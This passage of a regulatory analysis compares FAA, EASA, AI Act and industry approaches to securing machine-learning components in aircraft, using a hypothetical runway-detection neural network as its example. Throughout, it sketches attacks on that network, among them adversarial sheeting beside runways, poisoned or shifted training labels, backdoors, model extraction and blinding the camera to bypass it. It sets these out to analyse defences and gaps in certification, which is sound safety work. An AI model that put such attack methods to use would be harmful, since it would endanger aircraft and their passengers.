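| Protection | Effective strategies against all adverse impacts | Mitigation as necessary for safety, functionality and continued airworthiness | Mitigation as necessary |

### Savings and the match with EASA

The FAA issued 68 cybersecurity special conditions from 2013 to 2022. It estimates that each one takes about 170 hours of its staff's time and costs $13,498. If it would otherwise issue the same number over the next ten years, replacing them all with a general rule would save 11,560 hours and about $918,000 before discounting, or roughly $92,000 a year. The FAA had too little information to estimate what applicants would save.

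Such a small sum would hardly justify a new rule by itself. The larger benefit is likely to come from matching EASA's rules. Where American and European rules differ, a manufacturer that wants approval in both places must meet both or obtain an exemption or equivalent. The FAA had also seen that issuing special conditions repeatedly could lead to different criteria for different projects.

The proposal would do less to change the level of protection. The FAA writes that the rule would generally reflect current practice and would not significantly affect applicants. Bloomberg Law's *Airplane Cyber Rules Get Timid Updates Amid Evolving Threats* (2024) reported that Joseph Saunders, who heads the security vendor RunSafe Security, questioned whether the rule would strengthen defences. Saunders sells such defences and has an interest in stricter rules, but the FAA's description of its own proposal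 supports him on this point.

### Status in 2026

The proposal does not bind anyone until the FAA issues a final rule. As of 1 June 2026, the FAA had not sent one to the White House budget office for approval, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), a blog post. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), a list last updated on 15 September, includes no final cybersecurity rule. This is weak evidence that none has been issued, because the list also omits a 2026 final rule on radio altimeters.

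In June 2026, the FAA proposed a broader revision of its standards for large aeroplanes, partly to reduce the number of special conditions and exemptions. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) lists changes to cabins, emergency exits, propeller controls and thrust reversers, but no cybersecurity changes.

An applicant who wants to put a runway detector on an airliner today would therefore still work under special conditions. Whether a modification to an existing aircraft needs them depends on connectivity. Honeywell's 757 needed them because outside networks would gain access to isolated systems, and a detector that exchanged data with the airline would probably need them too. If the designers kept the detector off every network, the FAA might see no reason for a cybersecurity condition, even though an attacker could still reach the neural network through the camera. This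 is an inference from the 757 conditions, which do not discuss such a case.

### Small aircraft and helicopters

The proposed section 25.1319 is in part 25 of the FAA's regulations, which covers transport category aeroplanes. Flying's *FAA Proposes New Cybersecurity Standards for Aircraft* describes these as aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats or a maximum take-off weight above 19,000 pounds. Smaller aeroplanes come under part 23, and helicopters under parts 27 and 29. The FAA proposed no cybersecurity provisions for these aircraft, although it says EASA wrote some.

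The FAA explains briefly that it considers the existing rules in parts 23, 27 and 29 sufficient, and that the 2016 report mainly recommended changes to policy rather than regulation for these aircraft. For helicopters, it relies on sections 27.1301, 27.1309, 29.1301 and 29.1309. These correspond to sections 25.1301 and 25.1309 for large aeroplanes, which the FAA, in the same proposal, calls inadequate for dealing with cybersecurity vulnerabilities. There may be good reasons to treat helicopters differently, such as fewer connections or fewer passengers, but the FAA does not give them.

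The runway detector, a learned component, flies on a light aircraft, so section 25.1319 would not apply to that aircraft even if the FAA adopted its proposal unchanged. The applicant would have to meet the general requirements of part 23 and agree with the FAA on what security they require. The FAA could add a special condition if it found those requirements inadequate. An applicant who also wanted European approval would have to satisfy EASA's provisions anyway, so the lack of a specific security rule matters most for a manufacturer that sells only in the United States.

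The FAA and the Transportation Security Administration have proposed separate cybersecurity duties for the drone sector. Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* describes part of the proposal, under which service providers would have to limit employees' access to what their jobs require, prepare for cyberattacks and respond to them. These duties concern the organisation and its networks rather than the design of the aircraft, which section 25.1319 covers.

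### Whether the rule should mention machine learning

Neither the proposal nor the conditions for the 757 mention machine learning. Readers have to infer the arguments for and against naming it from the texts, although Airbus and the FAA argued over a similar question in 2007.

The main argument for general wording is that the word "all" makes the proposed duty depend on an attack's effect on safety, whatever technique the attacker uses. As under EASA's rules, an applicant would have to assess poisoned training data even though DO-356A gives no method for it, provided that the poisoning counts as an IUEI and could endanger the aircraft. If the rule instead listed known attacks, applicants might treat the list as complete. The list would also soon be out of date, since almost ten years passed between the FAA's request to its committee and the proposal. General wording has lasted so far, and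 in 2026 the FAA is still using the sentences it wrote for the 787 in 2007, with small changes, for the 757.

The first argument against is that "all" covers only IUEIs, and paint beside a runway may not be an unauthorised electronic interaction. The FAA also explains mitigation mainly in terms of blocking unauthorised access and preventing malicious changes. Replacing the detector's parameter file fits that description well, but putting a misleading scene in front of the camera fits it less well because the attacker neither enters nor alters a system.

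Airbus's question about when a risk counts as mitigated also applies to neural networks. For conventional software, DO-326A and its companions answer much of it, and the draft circular relies on the guidance already in use. If that guidance does not explain how to rate an attack on a neural network, each applicant will have to work that out with the FAA. Two makers of similar detectors could then face different requirements, even though the FAA wants to end such inconsistency.

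A general rule could also remove one point at which the FAA scrutinizes new technology. To issue a special condition, the FAA must decide what is new about a design and why existing rules do not cover it. Once section 25.1319 covers all IUEIs, an applicant can argue that a learned component raises no new security question. The FAA could reject that argument, since it acknowledges in a footnote that it may still occasionally need cybersecurity special conditions, but it does not say in the proposal what would prompt it to do so.

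A review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, offers some support for the FAA's general approach. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) compared the current and proposed certification processes with key practices for reducing cybersecurity risks and found that both align with all of them. It also noted that there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics. However, GAO drew these practices from NIST and from industry bodies including RTCA, whose standards the FAA already accepts. The result therefore shows that the FAA follows established practice, but gives little indication of whether that practice suits learned components.

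The objection about missing methods is the most serious, and new wording in section 25.1319 would not resolve it. Even if the rule named poisoning and adversarial inputs, applicants would still have no way to rate them or to show that a defence works. The advisory circular, or the standards it refers to, would be a better place for such methods because the FAA can revise its guidance without amending the rule.

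## EASA's view: the existing process applies, with additions for machine learning

EASA has given applicants more guidance than the FAA has on how to deal with attacks on learned components. In the 2024 concept paper that contains the Daedalean case, EASA writes that AMC 20-42 applies to airborne systems with learned components, "although contextualised to take into account the peculiarities of the AI/ML techniques". It adds three objectives, IS-01 to IS-03, under which the applicant identifies the risks specific to machine learning, documents how it will mitigate them, and verifies that the mitigation works.

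EASA presents the concept paper, known as Issue 02, as a first set of usable objectives and expects to refine them. The paper is not a rule, but EASA can already apply its objectives to a project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which EASA and the applicant settle a technical question. The FAA uses issue papers in much the same way.

### The case for keeping the existing process

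EASA summarizes the security process as three activities: assessing risks, mitigating them until they are acceptable, and checking the mitigation through analysis, robustness testing and reviews. None of these depends on whether a programmer or a training program produced the software. EASA therefore considers that existing requirements, including CS 25.1319, remain valid for systems with learned components. It expects no change to the certification rules for systems that assist people or cooperate with them under close supervision.

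Much of the assessment of the runway detector would look familiar. The main threat condition is a false deviation on the display. Its severity depends on what the crew sees and has time to do, so engineers can grade it without knowing why the network put the corners in the wrong place. The maintenance port and the loader lie on the security perimeter, as they do for the altitude displays. A digital signature protects a parameter file just as it protects a conventional program, and the software around the network is conventional.

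A single process also helps with attacks that cross from conventional parts of the system to learned ones. Suppose an intruder copies the parameter file from the maker's server, uses it to compute a pattern that causes the network to make errors, and lays out sheeting with that pattern beside a runway. The attack begins as an ordinary break-in and ends as an evasion attack. If one team assessed the server under the security standards and another assessed the network under a separate AI procedure, neither might see the whole path. EASA does not make this argument explicitly, but it warns that attacks on learned components can be preliminary steps to more complex ones.

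According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants regulators to certify AI systems to the same standards as any other system in civil aviation. It worries that the label "AI" could otherwise be used to justify a lower level of control. It also considers "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can follow, unsuitable for such uses. Many neural networks would be hard to certify under that standard.

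EASA considers the existing process sound and its requirements still valid, provided that additional means of compliance and standards close the gaps. Some of the methods for applying the process to a neural network are still missing. EASA expects some of this material from Working Group 72 and Special Committee 216, which wrote ED-202A and DO-326A, and some from a joint committee on AI run by EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE.

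### Identifying the risks

IS-01 requires the applicant to identify the security risks that could affect safety for each AI-based system "and its data sets". The applicant therefore has to ask how someone could corrupt the training pictures and what the detector would then do, even though the pictures are not carried on the aircraft and the survey company that takes them is outside the aircraft's security perimeter. In an ordinary assessment, the applicant might assume that such a supplier delivers sound material.

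For each objective, EASA gives "anticipated" means of compliance, which are methods it currently expects to be acceptable. For IS-01, the applicant should consider evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks. EASA adds a provision on poisoning for the organisations involved, because that risk arises largely in their work.

A diagram in the concept paper places the threats along the life cycle of the learned component. This is useful because an attack can happen long before the wrong output it causes. If the detector shows a false deviation on an approach, the attacker may have laid sheeting beside the runway that morning, replaced the parameter file at the last update, or moved the marked corners two years earlier. An applicant who looked only at the finished aircraft would miss the moved corners.

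EASA takes its definitions and much of its list of threats from ENISA's 2021 report. ENISA groups the threats under six headings: evasion, oracle attacks, poisoning, disclosure of the model or its data, compromise of the application's components, and failure or malfunction. For the detector, disclosure would include theft of the parameter file, and compromise of components would include a malicious software library on the rented computers that train the network.

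ENISA wrote its list for every industry, so an aircraft maker has to adapt it. The list includes failures and malfunctions, which belong to the safety assessment when they are accidental. It also doesn't relate threats to aviation's severity grades, so the applicant must do this by working out what each attack would do to the display and the crew. EASA warns that the set of threats will change with the application and over time. Addressing only the six headings would therefore not satisfy IS-01 if the detector had some other weakness.

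### Mitigating them and checking the result

Under IS-02, the applicant documents how it will address the risks it has found. EASA expects security controls specific to machine learning in addition to the usual ones, and refers applicants to ENISA's report, which lists them in a table. One is to add adversarial examples to the training data. The detector's maker could train the network on correctly labelled pictures that show misleading paint or sheeting near the runway.

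ENISA also recommends reducing the information that a model gives out, which would hinder an attacker who queries a second-hand detector on a workbench. Such an attacker could use the detector's uncertainty estimate to see whether a small change to a picture had brought the network closer to a mistake. But the estimate also flags doubtful pictures for the rest of the system, so the maker could not remove it without losing a safety feature. The maker could instead keep the estimate inside the unit and encrypt it on any external connection.

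IS-03 requires the applicant to validate and verify that the controls reduce the risks to an acceptable level. EASA expects the applicant to do this during the normal verification steps of development, using tests suited to each threat. It mentions adversarial test cases for evasion and a poisoning test called STRIP, which the applicant could run before the model enters service.

How strictly these objectives apply depends on the security assurance level (SAL). According to EASA, the applicant may have to satisfy an objective with or without independence, or negotiate it with the authority. Independence generally means that someone other than the developer checks the work. This is somewhat circular because the applicant assigns a SAL to a security measure only after a risk assessment, and IS-01 is part of that assessment. The applicant would have to start with a provisional SAL and revise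 it.

Applicants who cannot fully meet EASA's objectives on training or on explaining the model's behaviour may compensate by adding another layer of protection, but EASA does not intend that layer to make up for gaps in the security assessment. The maker of the detector could still use an independent monitor as a security control, but would have to show that it worked against the relevant attacks.

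### What learning assurance can contribute

EASA notes that some of ENISA's controls match its own objectives for learning assurance, the evidence that a component was properly trained and tested. Those objectives include checks on the model's stability across its whole operational design domain (ODD) and on its robustness in adverse conditions. The match is only partial, but it lets an applicant use some of the same evidence for safety and security, as programmers do with DO-178C evidence.

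One is the estimate of how often the network will be wrong. Write *E*ᵢₙ for its average error on the pictures used in training, *E*ₒᵤₜ for its average error on the pictures it will meet in service, and *G* for an upper bound on the difference between them, the generalisation gap. Then

*E*ₒᵤₜ ≤ *E*ᵢₙ + *G*.

If the applicant defines the error to reflect the hazard, it can use this bound to estimate the probability of a failure. EASA cautions that such errors are averages and acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult. Suppose the bound shows that the detector badly misplaces the runway in at most one picture in 10,000. Safety engineers can use that figure, but it is little help in judging how hard an attack would be, because an attacker looks for the pictures that the detector gets badly wrong.

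The other part is coverage of the ODD. EASA wants evidence that testing has left no safety gaps in it, and suggests dividing the range of conditions into small boxes and examining each. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes proving full coverage as a significant engineering hurdle when the ODD has many dimensions. With only six conditions, such as altitude, distance and brightness, and ten intervals for each, the detector's ODD would have one million boxes.

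Even complete coverage of those boxes would not rule out an evasion attack. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and an attacker can alter any that record the ground beside the runway. The altered scene has the same altitude, distance and brightness as the original, so it falls into the same box. Testers may have examined many pictures from that box without seeing the harmful one. Even an applicant with excellent learning assurance therefore has to do separate work to meet the security objectives.

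### Unproven defences and safe failure

EASA concedes that no commonly recognised protection measures have been proven effective in all cases, because researchers are still studying the security of machine learning. It concludes that the protection of a learned component may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. It therefore wants designers to make such systems resilient and "capable of failing safely and securely" under new and unforeseen attacks.

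The concession makes it hard for an applicant to argue, under AMC 20-42, that a neural network interpreting camera images has no identifiable vulnerabilities. The applicant will mostly have to show that the remaining vulnerabilities cannot lead to an unacceptable effect, by designing the rest of the system to limit the harm if an attack causes the network to produce wrong output.

The detector could fail safely by removing the guidance from the display and alerting the crew, and fail securely by still rejecting unsigned files and blocking access to other equipment after it has failed. But the system must first detect that something is wrong. EASA expects a learned component to have monitoring that recognises inputs outside its ODD, and acknowledges that this is much more complicated for images than for simple sensor values. Such a monitor may not flag an image of a real runway in clear daylight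 with a deceptive pattern beside it.

An independent source of information would be a stronger check. If conventional software compared the detected runway with a stored map and the aircraft's satellite navigation position, an attacker would have to deceive both the camera and the navigation system, or keep the error small enough to pass the comparison. The designers would have to decide how large a disagreement should trigger the alert, because too low a threshold would cause false alarms that the crew might learn to ignore.

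EASA's demand for safe failure is more convincing than a demand for perfect defences would be, because applicants can meet it with techniques already trusted in aviation. It also makes IS-03 hard to interpret, because the applicant must verify that a control is effective when EASA knows of none that works in every case. The most sensible reading is that the applicant verifies the whole arrangement, including monitors and crew procedures, against the attacks it has identified, and deals with new attacks through continued monitoring. In September 2026, *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) suggested that other aviation authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage cyber threats after deployment.

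### The limit on criticality

EASA will also initially accept only applications in which the learned component contains no items at design assurance levels A or B, the two most critical levels, and it sets corresponding limits for air traffic software. It does so because it has little operational experience with its guidance and because some means of compliance for the highest levels do not exist yet. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first applications might be systems that alert pilots to a possible runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other traffic.

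On a large aeroplane, engineers normally assign level A to functions whose failure could be Catastrophic, level B to Hazardous ones and level C to Major ones. A malfunction in a level C component should not be able to cause anything worse than a Major effect, and neither should an attack that only makes the component give wrong outputs. This protection holds even if every defence inside the network fails.

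The limit is less strict for small aircraft, where regulators accept lower assurance levels for the same severity. A level C system on a small aircraft can therefore cause harm worse than Major.

Backups are a second weakness. Engineers can often assign a component a lower level because it has an independent backup, but an attacker may defeat both. EASA guards against part of this problem by not allowing applicants to lower the levels of items inside a learned component. Where a design relies on two independent items, applicants should also check that the items' errors are uncorrelated. Two networks trained on the same survey pictures could fail that check if someone had poisoned the pictures.

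Severity grades also describe the effect on a single aircraft. A poisoned network can be installed in hundreds of aircraft, and an attacker could trigger its backdoor at several airports on the same day. Each event might count as Major, yet together they could ground a fleet. The limit on criticality does not address this combined effect, and EASA intends to revisit the limit once it has more experience with machine learning. Relaxing it would mean relying more on defences that EASA currently regards as unproven.

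### The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to the kinds of attack the article names. The table compares these attacks with those in EASA's means of compliance for IS-01.

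| Attack | EASA, for IS-01 | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Named, as evasion | Named, as adversarial examples or model evasion |
| Poisoned training data | Named | Named |
| Manipulated ready-made model, used as a starting point for training | Not named separately | Named, as model poisoning |
| Repeated querying of the model | Named, as an oracle attack | Partly covered, as confidentiality attacks |
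| Altered parameter file of the finished model | Not named separately | Not named separately |

The lists are similar, and their differences matter less than they seem to because both texts also impose a general duty that covers an altered parameter file. Under learning assurance, EASA requires an impact assessment before an applicant reuses a ready-made model. A detector maker that started from a downloaded network would be wise to assess that network under IS-01 as well.

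Article 15 of the AI Act applies to makers of aircraft components only indirectly, through Article 108, which amended the Basic Regulation, the EU law that is the legal basis for EASA's rules. Under that amendment, the European Commission must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, when it adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. EASA and the national authorities keep their existing roles in certification and enforcement.

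Article 108 already covered airworthiness rules. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the duty to other aviation rules. According to the online commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, seven more articles of the Basic Regulation gained the same paragraph as a technical correction. The European Parliament's briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls the aviation amendments minor. They change little for a company that designs a runway detector.

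The words "taken into account" give EASA considerable discretion. It can translate Article 15 into aviation's terms, so that an applicant grades a poisoning attack by its effect on the aircraft instead of running a second, unrelated assessment. But the wording sets no minimum level of protection. The same omnibus is stricter on machinery, for which the Commission must adopt rules that reflect the AI Act's requirements, ensure a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. The new aviation paragraphs contain no comparable standard or deadline.

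Technical detail may come from outside aviation. *prEN 18282* (SIST, 2026) is a draft European standard with cybersecurity specifications for AI systems. If EASA referred to the finished standard, applicants would have a common set of specifications, but they would still need to connect these to threat conditions and assurance levels.

### From concept paper to regulation

EASA is now turning the concept paper into rules. Its plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is based on Issue 02 and divides the work into general requirements for all of aviation and later adaptations for each field. EASA intends to amend regulations including Part-IS and those on initial airworthiness, along with the related certification specifications and means of compliance. This may be consistent with its view that existing requirements such as CS 25.1319 remain valid, since an amendment may only link them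 to the new framework.

EASA published the general part first, on 10 November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal covers assurance, ethics and human factors, and applies to AI that helps people or cooperates with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses.

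Two features of the proposal affect security. EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit the criticality of AI systems, as in the concept paper, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Training has to take place offline, and new versions of a model reach users through controlled, documented changes. An attacker who repeatedly showed the detector false scenes in flight could therefore mislead it on those approaches, but would need to gain access to the training data, the training process or an update to change its behaviour permanently.

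On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), the proposal extends the scope to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward; symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge; and advanced automation. EASA mentions no change to the security objectives of Issue 02 in the announcement.

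The wider scope nevertheless makes those objectives more important. Advanced automation includes operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The runway detector's last defence is a pilot who can compare the display with the view outside. Without a pilot on board, the system would have to detect the deception and respond. Reinforcement learning also changes where poisoning can occur, because an attacker might alter the simulator or the reward instead of labelled images.

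A second proposal is meant to connect the general framework to the rules for each field of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned to issue it in 2026. It had not appeared by 10 September, when Ryan still described it as a future step. EASA's list of consultations, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, showed only one proposal from the first months of the year, on aerodromes.

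This second proposal is likely to matter more for aircraft security than the first, because it is the natural place for EASA to say how applicants should adapt AMC 20-42 to a neural network and whether IS-01 to IS-03 will become part of it. Until then, EASA has to apply the objectives project by project, with the same risk of inconsistency that the FAA sees in its special conditions.

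## The industry critics' view: the existing standards leave gaps

EASA expects industry committees to supply some of the methods that applicants still lack. In February 2024, the civil aviation cybersecurity subcommittee of the Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade group, warned that the committees writing standards for machine learning were guarding only against unintentional errors, not deliberate attacks.

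The critics are industry insiders. Stefan Schwindt of GE Aerospace, who chairs the subcommittee, wrote the paper with colleagues from Honeywell and Northrop Grumman. He and Anup Raje of Honeywell also attend meetings of Working Group 72 and Special Committee 216, which wrote ED-202A and DO-326A. Both appear in the minutes of a December 2025 meeting, RTCA and EUROCAE's *EUROCAE WG-72 Meeting #83 / RTCA SC-216 Meeting #74 Joint Plenary* (2026). Their account of what the standards lack therefore deserves some trust, although the paper is short, reports no experiment and does not go through the standards clause by clause. The three companies also have a commercial interest. They want guidance so that regulators can approve machine learning, and the paper warns that its absence would delay products.

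### Why a flawless program is not enough

The subcommittee accepts that the existing standards deal with part of the problem. Software that runs a neural network can have the same weaknesses as any other software, such as faulty code for reading outside data, and existing processes largely address these. For example, fuzzing would expose a loader that mishandles a false file length, whether the file contained a conventional program or the runway detector's parameters.

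But a model can be dangerous even if its implementation has almost no defects. The Aerospace Industries Association points to two further sources of risk, the training data and the environment in which the maker builds the model. If someone had moved the marked corners in the training pictures, the display would show a false deviation even if programmers had implemented the detector's formula *f(x; θ)* without error and the loader had checked the signature on every parameter file. The signature proves only that the maker released the file. The subcommittee concludes that DO-178C, DO-326A, DO-356A and DO-330, a standard for qualifying software tools, may help secure the application on the aircraft but are "insufficient for complete protection of the aircraft".

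It names four threats that the guidance does not address:

- Data poisoning skews the training data in order to change the model's outputs.
- Bias introduction is similar, but it slants the output without manipulating the complete model. If an employee of the survey company shifted every marked corner a few pixels to the left, the detector would still find runways but would guide aircraft slightly off the centreline.
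- In a "model logic threat", an attacker extracts a deployed model and reverse-engineers it in order to influence future training.
- Model bypassing creates conditions in which the system does not use the model at all.

EASA does not name bypassing among the attacks to consider for IS-01, its objective on identifying risks, and one of EASA's safeguards could make bypassing easier. EASA wants a monitor for pictures outside the operational design domain (ODD). An attacker could set off this monitor by dazzling the camera with a bright light, and the detector would then remove its guidance. Losing the guidance is less dangerous than following false guidance, at least while the pilot can see the runway, but the applicant should still assess the loss as a threat condition.

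The subcommittee's list also omits evasion, in which the model runs normally but gives a wrong answer because of, say, sheeting beside the runway. Evasion requires no access to any computer, and an applicant who relied on the list alone would miss it. The subcommittee may have intended its four threats only as examples, since it refers readers to longer catalogues of attacks from Microsoft and from OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance.

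### Ground software and the work of licensed people

DO-278A, known as ED-109A in Europe, is the counterpart to DO-178C for ground software used in air traffic management, communication, navigation and surveillance. It grades software by the harm that errors could cause. DO-326A and DO-356A cover the protection of airborne software against attack, but the Aerospace Industries Association found no equivalent security standard for software developed to DO-278A. Committees were preparing standards to support Part-IS, but these would cover an organisation's information technology and operational equipment in general, not how to build an individual application securely. A supplier could therefore run a well-protected network and still have no security standard to follow when training a model to predict conflicts between aircraft.

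SAE International's *Commercial Aircraft Information Security, Part 2, Risk Assessment Methodology* (2026) closes a small part of this gap by giving airlines a method for assessing ground systems that support connected aircraft or exchange data with them. According to the RTCA and EUROCAE minutes, the method builds on two NIST guides and bases the likelihood of a threat only on the attacker's capability. Members debated whether it should also reflect changes in technology. The method leaves these changes out mainly because airlines have to repeat the assessment every six months. It can help an airline assess the maintenance laptop that loads the detector's parameters, but it is not a standard for developing air traffic software or training a model.

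The subcommittee also considers work for which no certified software exists today. The aviation industry trusts mechanics and pilots because they are trained and licensed. Suppose a maintenance company replaces a licensed inspector with a neural network that runs on an office computer and checks photographs of engine blades for cracks. The standards for airborne software do not apply because the network is not on the aircraft, and the inspector's licence does not cover the network. Someone who added mislabelled photographs to the training data could cause the network to miss a certain kind of crack.

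DO-330 is a precedent in aviation for replacing human work with software. It lets a developer qualify a tool that performs a step in software development, so that the result is as trustworthy as a person's. But DO-330 supports the processes of DO-178C and DO-278A, which don't include inspecting engine blades. The subcommittee wants guidance on how to show that models that take over such work are properly developed, protected and certified, even where nobody certifies the human activity. A revision of DO-326A could not provide this, because it covers the security of the aircraft and its systems.

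### The request to the AI committee

The subcommittee sent its request to the joint committee on AI, made up of SAE's G-34 and EUROCAE's Working Group 114. This committee has been working on a standard for machine learning in aviation since 2019, which SAE will publish as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. The Aerospace Industries Association asked the committee to cover protection against attack in the first issue. The guidance was to cover models on aircraft and on the ground, and the environment in which developers train them. RTCA, which was planning its own AI committee, would deal with specific technologies.

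The subcommittee wrote that such guidance was urgent because, without it, applicants might be unable to show that their products are free of vulnerabilities that affect safety, and regulators cannot approve a product without that evidence.

The committee did not do what the subcommittee asked. When it presented its draft to the FAA in August 2025, its slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) listed information security as out of scope for the first issue. It had approved a security subgroup, SG-9, only that July, 17 months after the request. SG-9 was still writing its charter and planned to start with a gap analysis.

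ED-324 is late. The committee was aiming for June 2026 when it gave the presentation. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026, and in late October the group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The page gives the same date for a separate draft report assessing the information security concerns of AI-based systems. Since security has its own report, the first issue of ED-324 will probably not cover it.

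### What ARP6983/ED-324 offers against an attacker

ED-324 sets out a process for learning assurance. The committee's first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), explains why aviation needs such a process. According to the SAE International and EUROCAE slides, people design conventional software for other people to understand, and they can trace its source code to functional requirements. Nobody can directly trace the values in a neural network to a requirement.

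The committee treats this as a safety problem, but it also matters for security. A reviewer of conventional software who finds a routine that serves no requirement can ask why it is there, and may discover that someone planted it. In the runway detector, a reviewer can't find a backdoor this way, because it would be spread across parameters that all look alike.

The draft does limit the damage an attack could do. It covers only supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and only models that stay fixed after training. Applicants cannot use it for components above design assurance level (DAL) C or the corresponding levels for air traffic software. EASA has set the same ceiling, and it has the same weaknesses.

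Requirements on data quality could also expose crude poisoning. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) recommends evidence that the data are at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate. An accuracy check would probably catch corners marked far from the runway, but it might miss a few hundred altered pictures among a million. A data set that has all four properties when checked can also still be open to tampering later.

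Testing the finished model has a similar limit. The SAE International and EUROCAE slides treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, so a detector with an undiscovered backdoor would count as correct.

### Two committees and a missing method

EASA's rulemaking does not yet fill the gap. EUROCAE reports that EASA's first proposal on AI refers to the draft of ED-324. At the December 2025 meeting of the security committees, EASA said that this proposal does not cover cybersecurity. According to the RTCA and EUROCAE minutes, EASA was considering how to adapt the security rules to machine learning, specifically through activities on the data sets used to build models. The subcommittee had found no guidance on this subject.

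The minutes also record that the second proposal would add requirements for organisations but none on information security. If EASA keeps to that plan, the proposal will not explain how to apply AMC 20-42 to a neural network. The entry is only a brief summary of a spoken update, and EASA may have changed its plans since.

The security group responsible for DO-356A spent the meeting on older aircraft, modifications, off-the-shelf components and the relationship between security and design assurance levels. Its part of the minutes does not mention machine learning. The group planned to finish ER-042, its answers to common questions, before starting on DO-356B, a revised standard. ER-042 came out in July 2026, according to Papageorgiou.

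Responsibility for the missing methods is therefore split between two committees. The security committee has not revised its methods for assessing attacks to cover machine learning, and the AI committee has left attacks to a new subgroup, SG-9. The AI committee published its first report on gaps in April 2021, and its standard was still a draft more than five years later, in October 2026. SG-9 has a narrower task and may be quicker, but its first product will again be an assessment of concerns, which won't give applicants a method to follow.

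### Proposals for a separate assurance scale

The subcommittee also wants new assurance levels for the aspects of software that are unique to machine learning. It presents a diagram by Wes Ryan of Northrop Grumman showing three dimensions that committees could use to define them. One dimension is learning assurance, which the Aerospace Industries Association says should include safeguarding the training data against cybersecurity risks. Developers would then have to protect the data more strictly for more critical components. The subcommittee does not define the levels or say what each would require.

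Susanna Cox works out a scale in more detail in *AI-DAL* (2024), a proposal she wrote for the OWASP AI Exchange. She intended it for AI in general, from banking to criminal sentencing, and borrowed aviation's five levels because she saw AI regulators struggling to decide when security measures are good enough. Her scale grades an AI system by the worst consequences its total failure could have for other systems, for the organisation that runs it, and for people and society. The table compares her scale with the two that aviation already uses.

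| | Design assurance level (DAL) | Security assurance level (SAL) | AI-DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives the grade | Software or hardware | A security measure | An AI system |
| Basis | Severity of the effects of an error | Outcome of the security risk assessment | Severity of the effects of total failure |
| In the runway detector | The neural network and the software around it | The signature check in the loader | The neural network with its supporting software |
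| Requirements for each level | DO-178C for software | DO-356A | Left open |

AI-DAL would add a security grade for the learned component. In the detector, the signature check has a SAL, while the neural network has only a DAL. With an AI-DAL, the network's maker would have to meet security requirements for the data and training even if the risk assessment identified no particular attack on them.

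Cox deliberately leaves the likelihood of an attack and how it might happen out of the grade. A regulator could then change the measures it requires as attacks develop, without regrading every system. Aviation applicants could also assign the grade without the practical problem of first estimating how hard it is to fool a neural network.

However, the AI-DAL scale is too coarse for aircraft. Cox puts any physical harm to people in level A, whereas aviation's level C, in her summary, includes failures that may cause minor injuries. A component at aviation's level C, the highest that EASA and ED-324 currently allow, could therefore be graded the same as one that could destroy the aircraft. A regulator would have to keep aviation's severity grades to tell them apart.

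The proposed scale also lacks requirements. Cox proposes that developers write a certification plan, modelled on the one for aircraft software, and keep traceable records of how they met the requirements for their level, but leaves those requirements to later work. Agogino and colleagues similarly list evidence for learned components without saying how much is sufficient at each level of criticality. Until someone decides what each level requires, the detector's maker could learn from a new scale that the training data need strong protection, but not what counts as strong. The subcommittee's idea of building data security into learning assurance seems more useful for aviation, because ED-324 already adjusts its objectives according to the effect on safety.

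### Where the critics and EASA disagree

EASA and the subcommittee agree on more than the tone of the 2024 paper suggests. Both want to start with low-risk applications and protect the training data.

| Point | Aerospace Industries Association | EASA | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing security standards | Useful on the aircraft, but insufficient | Applicable, with additions | Mostly emphasis |
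| Poisoning and introduced bias | No protection in current guidance | The applicant must address poisoning and the data sets | Missing method |
| Extraction of the model | Not addressed by current guidance | Named, as an oracle attack | Missing method |
| Bypassing the model | Not addressed by current guidance | Not named, but within the general duty | Gap in EASA's list |
| Evasion | Not named | Named | Gap in the subcommittee's list |
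| Ground software | No security standard for developing it | AI guidance also extends to air traffic software | Missing method |
| Work of licensed people | No route to approval | Starts with AI that assists people or cooperates with them | Partly substance |
| Certification without a finished standard | May be impossible | Possible, project by project | Substance |

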